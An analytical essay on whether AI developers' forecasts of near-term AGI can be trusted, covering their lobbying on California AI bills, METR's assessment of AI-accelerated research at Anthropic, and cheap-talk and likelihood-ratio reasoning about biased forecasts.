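A narrower version of the charge, that developers seek an advantage over large rivals, is more plausible. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Complying would cost these companies little, but it would cost more for any large competitor that had been less careful. Anthropic argued that without such a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. Preventing this would help Anthropic commercially, but a company sincerely worried about safety would also want a law that prevented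 it.

The most suspicious part of Anthropic's record concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban.

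Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a free model of similar quality threatens its revenue. Safety rules could also be harder on open-weight developers, who can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" without specifying which. None of this shows that the company wants to suppress open models, but a bill that regulated them would test the capture charge better than SB 53 did.

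Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his government post. He warned that an AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and that developers would have to wait for their models to be approved. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, grants that big companies probably find rules easier to follow, but points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. A safety law might therefore help large developers a little and still be worth having.

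### The harms AI does now

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger of AI is already here, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power, according to Daily Sabah. The AI Now Institute says the AGI race gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". It also thinks that talk of AGI elevates technologists over people with direct experience of a field, such as nurses who could judge how AI should be used in patient care. Companies would gain from government inaction by avoiding expensive rules on employment, privacy and copyright. If developers were using AGI to distract governments from present harms, we would expect them to support laws against future catastrophes while resisting laws about those harms.

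OpenAI did nearly the opposite in 2024. In a letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said that states should leave the most dangerous risks, including biological and nuclear ones, to the federal government, and suggested that they work instead on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots, though it had its own reasons to be seen supporting the bill because it was already facing legal scrutiny over how ChatGPT dealt with young people.

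Anthropic's conduct fits the distraction charge somewhat better. It had asked legislators to remove provisions from SB 1047 on labour law and on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, and it later urged Newsom to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" if he signed the bill. Anthropic said the provisions had little to do with catastrophe, which may be true, but pricing rules bear directly on the concentrated power that worries Whittaker. In its White House submission, Anthropic did address job losses, asking for better official data on how workers use AI and for a study of how AI might change the tax base. Better data would help a government anticipate job losses but wouldn't protect anyone who lost a job.

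Lawmakers can also attend to both kinds of harm at once, as they have in California. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, SB 947 and two laws on auditing AI systems. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, CalChamber, a business group, led the opposition to SB 947.

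OpenAI used the prospect of AGI to argue for its side in a current dispute over copyright. In the company's submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, said that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to data regardless of the law. If American companies could not train on copyrighted work under fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspaper publishers and members of Hollywood objected, according to IAPP, and an open letter to the White House pointed out that the companies could afford to pay for licences. The distraction charge doesn't fit this case well, because OpenAI was openly asking the government to take its side against writers and artists.

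### Requests in the name of a race

The AI Now Institute also argues that talk of all-powerful AI encourages an arms race with China, in which the American government becomes the industry's "chief enabler". The best evidence for this is in the companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025. In OpenAI's, Lehane began by saying that America's AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In that sentence 2030 is China's deadline for taking the lead. OpenAI gave no date for AGI, but a hurried reader could easily take 2030 to be one.

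Both companies then asked for a great deal.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power and construction | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027; faster permits; use of federal land | Special zones with faster permits and exclusions from environmental review; more transmission lines |
| Public money | Existing federal funds for energy projects | Government purchase commitments and guarantees; tax credits and loans |
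| Chip exports | Tighter controls, including on Nvidia's H20 chip for China; smaller orders allowed without a licence | Strict controls on China; no limits on computing power for friendly countries |
| Government use of AI | AI help wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Faster security approval; funding for custom national security models |
| Safety testing | More government capacity to test; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary testing |
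| State laws | No request | Federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models |
| Copyright | No request | Protection for training on copyrighted work |

A near date for AGI makes many of these requests more persuasive. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, so 50 gigawatts would be enough for ten such training runs at once. OpenAI noted that new transmission lines can take ten years or more to build. If AGI were coming in 2045, the government could build them at the normal pace. Anthropic also forecast without hedging that powerful AI would arrive during Trump's term, which gave his officials a reason to act instead of leaving the matter to their successors.

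AGI was much less important to the companies' arguments in California. Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 were about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither relied on AGI, since a system could assist such misuse long before it counted as AGI. If any of the companies' dealings with government gave them a reason to predict AGI sooner, it was their requests for power, chips and contracts.

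The requests don't prove that the companies chose their dates to support them. Just Security found that submissions from industry, universities, civil society and the media converged on energy, export controls and federal override of state laws, so an organisation did not need to forecast AGI to raise these subjects. A developer that sincerely expected AGI in 2027 would also want more electricity by then. Export controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they also follow from Anthropic's stated fear of powerful AI in hostile hands. Amodei says the company gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

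Anthropic also invited scrutiny, which a company seeking only favours would have had little reason to do. It asked the government to preserve the federal AI Safety Institute and said that developers like itself should have to test their models if critical national security risks emerged. OpenAI's Lehane, by contrast, proposed that companies could submit to voluntary federal tests in exchange for protection from liability under dozens of state AI laws, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025).

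### Heavier rules in one place, lighter rules in another

Developers can't be talking up AGI to get both heavier and lighter rules in the same bill. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting heavier rules, but he relies on the race argument himself when he says a regulator would handicap America against China. The accusations are easier to reconcile if we consider each company and bill separately.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the industry as a whole badly. OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on the same day that Anthropic cautiously approved of it. OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Google and Meta also raised concerns, according to ThePrint. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied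 that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision". That was roughly true, since OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead.

But OpenAI's idea of federal regulation changed. Seven months later, it asked the White House for a "purely voluntary" arrangement and named SB 1047 as an example of the state laws Congress should override, although Newsom had already vetoed it. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the federal agency that tests models, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements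 without doing anything new. We would expect this from a company that wanted lighter state rules, whatever it believed about AGI.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, two auditing laws that Newsom signed that day and that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed. The laws set standards for auditors but don't require developers to hire one, and an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Supporting the laws therefore placed little burden on OpenAI.

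Mandatory national rules could cost OpenAI far more, depending on what Congress wrote. They could also give it the override of state laws that it wanted in 2025, so even a sincere request for stricter federal rules might be partly an attempt to loosen California's. Less than three weeks later, on September 29, OpenAI and Anthropic were among six companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An administration that prefers self-regulation can now cite the accord as a reason not to pass a binding law, even if the companies that signed it still want one.

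The developers say they ask for rules because they believe the risk is real. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. The developers' explanation fits some of Anthropic's conduct better than the critics' does. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have welcomed. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

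Anthropic's preference for penalties after a catastrophe is harder to explain by belief in the risk. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade a developer to prevent a $500 million cyberattack, but it would be useless against a disaster that left nobody alive to sue. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, that its own policy had proved ambiguous in many places when first applied to a product, and that a state agency might make bad rules compulsory. It would still have let the state intervene early against imminent catastrophic risks. These arguments are reasonable, but they also favoured the version of the bill that would have constrained Anthropic least.

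## The defence that developers see evidence outsiders lack

Defenders of AI developers argue that the companies may profit from predicting AGI soon but are still better placed than anyone to know whether the prediction is true. Developers use their models for weeks or months before the public can. They know which training methods still improve models and which unpublished experiments failed. They can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. If models are helping to build better models, progress inside a company may be faster than its released products suggest, in which case outsiders who extrapolate from those products will predict AGI too late.

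The defence gained its best support in November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several outside forecasters then moved their dates for advanced AI closer. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi argues that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along and METR had only confirmed it.

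### How small training runs predict large ones

Before a developer pays for a very large training run, it can train a series of much smaller models in the same way and record how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. The error usually falls along a smooth curve:

error = E + a / Cᵇ

Here C is the computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants the developer estimates from the small runs. The developer can then calculate the error of a model far larger than any it has trained. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

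The constants depend on the training method, and only the developer knows them. Suppose that with method A, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the removable error by 20%, so three small runs give 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. Method B starts at 1.20 but improves by 25% each time, to 0.90 and then 0.675. B has the higher error in all three runs, but the lower error from the next step on. With a million times the computation of the smallest run, B's removable error is about 0.21 and A's is 0.26. A developer that has tried both knows that its next large model will beat anything its present method could produce, while outsiders see only products trained with A. If the constants were published, rivals would switch to B too, so the developer has a good commercial reason to keep them secret.

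Predictions based on small training runs are more useful for forecasting the next model than for forecasting AGI. There is no formula for working out from a model's error in predicting text whether it can do an accountant's job, and the trend found in small runs may change at a scale that nobody has tried.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when Anthropic polled them about it. Selected partners received it in April, and within weeks it had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anyone who used the products on sale in March to judge how well AI could find such flaws was badly out of date. The partners got access at least a few weeks after the researchers, and everyone else had to wait longer.

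By the autumn Anthropic had trained three more models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs ended in July, in August to September and in September to October. None had been released when METR published its assessment on November 5, more than three months after the first was finished.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work, according to News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*. In October the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model, which it still had not released. By then the public had known of the model for about a month, and OpenAI must have had it for longer.

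Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, while others remained unverified. A formal proof lets outsiders confirm what a model achieved without access to it. They still can't tell how many problems the model failed to solve, or how much help it had.

### What Anthropic measures inside the company

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

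The models were all given the same task, so the improvement from one to the next is informative. The figure of 52 is much less informative because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. People had also set the goal and the scoring in advance, so Claude did not have to decide what was worth trying.

Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement too. It picked 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong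 choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude had become good at spotting researchers' mistakes, which is easier than matching their good decisions.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had again chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

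The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers far more of its work. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is partly Claude's assessment of itself. If any upward bias in the ratings was the same in both months, the rise would be real even if 26% is too high.

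*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass half in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. But a company is likely to hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of its research could take much longer to automate than the first.

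Anthropic's staff report even larger effects. In the March poll, the median estimate among 130 employees on research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic considered somewhat too high. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about twelve times. These figures came from casual Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

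METR had good reason to be wary. In its 2025 trial, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 of their own tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

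### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the rate of improvement in AI capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with Claude Opus 5.5, saying it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. A company that wanted only to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to publish that finding. According to thezvi, the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

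Six weeks later, METR gave a higher figure, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

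The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models almost twice as fast even though AI's contribution falls short of a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, well past the doubling threshold.

The system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had yet to release. With only the public models, thezvi concedes, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Here the defenders are right that people inside the company could see important evidence that outsiders could not.

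However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration. But METR thought its figure could be too low for predicting future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

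Anthropic has since made a stronger claim. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the prospectus claim depends on models that no outsider can test, and Anthropic made it to investors the same month it sold them shares.

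In its safety reports, Anthropic seems to have erred in the opposite direction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by July 15. METR also said the public version of the Risk Report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

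Critics who think Anthropic exaggerates its progress need to explain why it understated that progress in August. Perhaps Anthropic tailored each document to its audience, since a company may not want to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold but will be glad to tell investors that its research is speeding up. Anthropic may also have found the pace hard to measure, as METR did.

### OpenAI's slower figures

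OpenAI's internal data offer less support for the idea that AI will soon do research by itself. The futurist Naam used them in September 2026 to question forecasts of runaway progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He read an OpenAI chart as showing that the length of real research tasks its models could complete 80% of the time had stayed at around 15 minutes of human work. Naam accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI, but calculated that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

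By November, Naam had newer figures. He wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% time horizon had grown between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He found a similar contrast in data from Google. His explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out the messier problems that fill most of a researcher's day.

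Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. A researcher whose assistant reliably finishes 15-minute jobs can get much more done in a day, even if the assistant can't run a project. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because, he said, it had not released anything as detailed as OpenAI had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's models would do better on the same measure.

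### From next year to 2030

If a developer is four months ahead of the public, it has already seen a third of what outsiders will learn over the next year, but only a twelfth of what they will learn over the next four years. Its lead is a good reason to listen to its predictions for 2027, but a much weaker reason to accept its predictions for 2030.

The advantage of seeing evidence early is also temporary. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. The public has since had better models than any Anthropic was testing then, so those models can no longer be hidden evidence for that date. A training method can stay secret for longer than a model, but if it works as well as the developer hopes, the results should appear in products before long.

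Evidence about the pace of progress is more relevant to 2030 than evidence about any single model. If Anthropic kept up twice its old pace for the four years to the end of 2030, it would make eight years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, which would give about five or twelve years' worth. Even 1.3 times would make AGI by 2030 more plausible than it was at the old pace, but all three figures assume that the acceleration lasts. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Even if it was right, three more years would remain before the end of 2030.

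Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not bring AGI closer at the same rate. As News India Times argues, AI has advanced most in fields such as coding and mathematics, where data are plentiful and answers are quick to check, whereas a possible cancer treatment takes years to test. Much of a developer's work is coding, so its most encouraging internal results come from a field where AI improves unusually easily.

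Developers seldom cite private evidence for their dates. Google DeepMind relied on published forecasts, and Anthropic's projection for 2027 extended METR's public trend. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he was looking at "a technological trend". Developers may be keeping their best reasons to themselves, but outsiders who accept the defence on that basis are crediting them with evidence they have not said they are using.

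Readers of METR's assessment face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers still have to decide how far to trust METR because they can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves.

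METR deserves a fair amount of trust. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and it has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. Still, its researchers wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and they were assessing the pace of research in 2026 rather than the date of AGI.

### What embedded evaluators could check

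In September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. With enough access, evaluators could confirm when each unreleased model finished training and how well it scores. They could rate a sample of Anthropic's research and compare their ratings with Claude's. They could also measure both companies' models on real research tasks at the same success rate, which would show whether Naam's findings apply to Anthropic.

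Embedded evaluators could test developers' private scaling predictions without revealing the methods behind them. Before training its next model, a developer would give the evaluators its predicted scores, and they would later publish how accurate those predictions were. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts for a future model. After several models, the public would know how far to trust a developer's view of the year ahead. A date for AGI would be harder to check this way, because it depends on models several generations away and on how their scores translate into ordinary work.

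Much will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it could not overrule the redaction. McCandlish called METR's study a good illustration of why evaluators are worth having. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before Anthropic promised them. He did not say whether any embedded evaluators had started work.

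## How much a forecast is worth when the forecaster profits from it

Outsiders can't check most of what AI developers know about their own research, so they have to decide how much weight to give the developers' word. Neither a company's profit from predicting that AGI is near nor its leaders' sincere belief in the prediction settles whether it is right, although some critics treat the profit as a refutation and some defenders treat the sincerity as confirmation. A roofer who makes money by telling people that their roofs leak may be right about a particular roof, or he may sincerely believe that it leaks and be wrong.

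### Deceit, wishful thinking and selection

An interest in near dates can distort a forecast in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

The simplest way profit could distort a forecast is deceit. An executive could privately expect AGI in 2045 and tell investors 2030. This lie would be hard to keep up in a company with thousands of employees, because internal plans would contradict the public statements, and some employees who had seen the plans would leave and could reveal it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly attacked it, but his attack makes little sense unless he thought the technology was powerful.

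Wishful thinking can bias a forecast even when the forecaster is honest. Estimating when AGI will arrive requires many uncertain judgements, such as how long chips will stay plentiful and how well skill at coding carries over to other work. If five such judgements each lean two years towards the answer the forecaster would like, the final date is ten years too early, though no single judgement looks unreasonable. Because he believes his forecast, he would pass a lie detector test and invest his own savings in the company, so even proof of his sincerity wouldn't show that the forecast is right.

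A selection effect can distort a company's forecasts even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose a thousand equally informed researchers make honest guesses about when AGI will arrive, spread evenly from 2030 to 2070. Those who guess 2030 have the most reason to found or join a company trying to build it. The company will then be full of people who expect AGI around 2030, even if the evidence points to 2050.

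AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in a collection of older predictions. The typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the typical AI researcher in other subfields. The sample was small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap, since people who work on AGI may know more about it. It treats two decades as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection.

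Shane Legg, who helped found a company to build AGI, forecast in 2011 an even chance of AGI by 2028. His forecast is hard to explain as deceit, but it is just what selection would produce, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found companies to build it.

Selection distorts a company's dates more than it distorts changes in those dates. Someone who joined Anthropic because he expected powerful AI by 2027 was likely to say 2027, but if he later says 2028, something has probably changed his mind. Outsiders may therefore learn more from Anthropic's move from early 2027 to 2028 than from either date.

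### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it proves false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a statement can convey when everyone knows that the speaker is biased. In their model, a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

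A version of the model in *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, is simple enough to apply to AGI. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years and that a company knows the date. Readers want to believe the true date, while the company wants them to believe a date four years too early. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the date readers believe and the date that side wants them to believe.

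If readers took exact dates at face value, the company would subtract four years from the truth. Readers would learn to add the four years back, the company would subtract more, and exact dates would soon mean nothing. But two vague messages, "soon" and "late", can survive:

- The company says "soon" if AGI is less than 28 years away, and readers take this to mean 14 years, the middle of the range.
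- It says "late" if AGI is more than 28 years away, and readers take this to mean 34 years.

The company has no reason to send the wrong message. If AGI were exactly 28 years away, it would want readers to believe 24. Readers would estimate 14 years on hearing "soon" and 34 on hearing "late", and these are equally far from 24, so either message would suit the company. It does better with "soon" if AGI is nearer than 28 years and with "late" if it is further away. "Soon" from this company therefore rules out only the last 12 of the 40 years. If its bias were one year instead of four, the company could distinguish up to four ranges of dates. With a bias of ten years or more, it could convey nothing about the date.

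Economists call that last outcome "babbling". Wolitzky notes that it is the only possible outcome when the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is. A company that wanted investors' money just as much whether AGI was five years away or fifty would be in this position. Real developers are probably not quite so indifferent, because they have to recruit staff, sign contracts for chips and keep customers who will notice if the promised abilities don't appear.

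Even a seller who only wants a sale can sometimes give useful advice. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but he can credibly say which is better, because he doesn't care which one he sells. His advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and the buyer also benefits. By the same logic, a developer who gains by exaggerating how soon AGI will come may still be a good guide to what AI will learn to do first.

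Lying can also have consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk, in which people can lie without penalty, as one extreme. At the other, people can withhold information but can't lie about it, and most real communication falls between the two. An executive who names a year in an interview risks little beyond embarrassment, whereas a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's formal mathematical proofs are near the extreme where lying is impossible, because outsiders can check them.

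A company with strong evidence would want to show it, so if it can prove what it knows but stays silent, there is reason for suspicion. By this reasoning, the developers' reluctance to cite private evidence for their AGI dates suggests that they have little, although they may only be keeping secrets from rivals.

### Putting numbers on a biased statement

A reader can judge a company's statement by asking how much more likely the company would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. The reader then multiplies their earlier odds that the statement is true by this number, called the likelihood ratio, to get the odds they should give it now.

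Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, based on other evidence. An AI company then says that AGI will arrive by 2030. Because saying so raises money either way, the company had a 95% chance of making the statement if it is true and an 85% chance if it is false. In 1,000 such cases, AGI arrives by 2030 in 200, and the company makes the statement in 190 of them. It also makes the statement in 680 of the other 800. The statement is therefore true in 190 of the 870 cases where the company makes it, or about 22%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, so the statement raises the reader's estimate by only about two percentage points.

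Now suppose the company is more careful, and would make the statement with 90% probability if it were true but only 30% if it were false, a ratio of 3. In 1,000 cases, the reader hears the statement 420 times, and it is true in 180 of those, or about 43%.

These percentages are invented, but the critics' argument has the same limit with any others. Showing that a company profits from predicting near dates can lower the ratio towards 1, at which point the company's statement is no evidence either way and the reader's estimate returns to 20%. It can't by itself lower the estimate to 10%, because the company would have to be more likely to predict AGI by 2030 when the prediction is false than when it is true.

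AI companies could talk more about AGI when their research is going badly. A company with disappointing results might need an exciting story to keep its investors, while one with a real breakthrough might keep quiet to avoid alerting its rivals. Alberto's argument that the AI companies were hurrying to sell shares before the AGI story lost its appeal is roughly of this kind. But anyone who makes that argument needs evidence that companies behave this way. The profit motive isn't enough, because companies have it whether their research is going well or badly.

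With the same numbers, a company's failure to predict AGI by 2030 is much more informative than its prediction. The company that says "AGI by 2030" 95% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false stays silent in only 10 of the 200 true cases, but in 120 of the 800 false ones. Its silence should therefore lower a reader's estimate from 20% to about 8%. This is a good reason to pay attention when Anthropic gives a later date shortly before selling shares.

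When several companies say the same thing, each statement after the first adds very little, because the companies compete for the same investors and read the same research. If their reasons were unrelated, hearing the first kind of statement from three companies would move the reader from 20% to about 26%.

The reader's 20% may also already reflect the developer's evidence. If he raised it because METR's tests show AI completing increasingly long tasks, he shouldn't raise it again because Anthropic cites those tests. When a developer gives public evidence for a date, readers can judge the evidence and ignore the developer. They need to rely on the developer's word only when it names a date without giving a reason, as Anthropic did on the first page of its March 2025 submission to the White House.

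### Preparing for something unlikely

A safety plan needs much less evidence than a forecast, and the probability estimate it relies on can come entirely from people with no stake in the developers' success.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how likely it was that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. In this scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can work as a robot in any home or factory. Economists gave it 14.0% on average. The lowest figure, 12.6%, came from superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

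A government could decide to pay for safety measures without relying on what Anthropic or OpenAI say about when AGI will arrive. Suppose the measures cost $2 billion and AGI would cause $1 trillion of damage without them. If they prevented only a tenth of that damage, or $100 billion, they would be worth buying at any chance of AGI above 2%. At the superforecasters' 12.6%, they would prevent an average of $12.6 billion of damage, more than six times their cost.

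The argument is weaker if the company that supplies the date also supplies the estimates of the damage and of how well its measures work, because it can exaggerate those too. It is also weaker if the measures would take only a year to put in place, since it may then be better to wait and see how AI develops. And the argument doesn't cover everything that developers ask for on the grounds that AGI is coming. A government that builds power stations for AI companies gives them something valuable whether or not AGI arrives, so it should ask whether the power stations would be worth having if AGI arrived at the most likely dates, as well as at the earliest ones.

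### When other industries forecast their own products

Forecasts about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, are a useful comparison. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected 273 public predictions, most of them from those companies and a handful of researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when cultured meat would reach the market had come due. Ten had come true, and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

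Just, the company that made the first sale, had missed two of its own deadlines. In February 2018, its head said that it would introduce a product by the end of that year. In early 2019, the company promised a chicken nugget in Asia that year. It first sold one in December 2020, at a private club in Singapore, and lost money on it. The post credits the company with one correct prediction, which it made in the week of the sale.

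Three of the first nine successes were also predictions that cultured meat was "at least" a certain number of years away, which would have been right no matter how late it arrived. Anthropic's phrase "could emerge as soon as" likewise can't be proved wrong by a late arrival.

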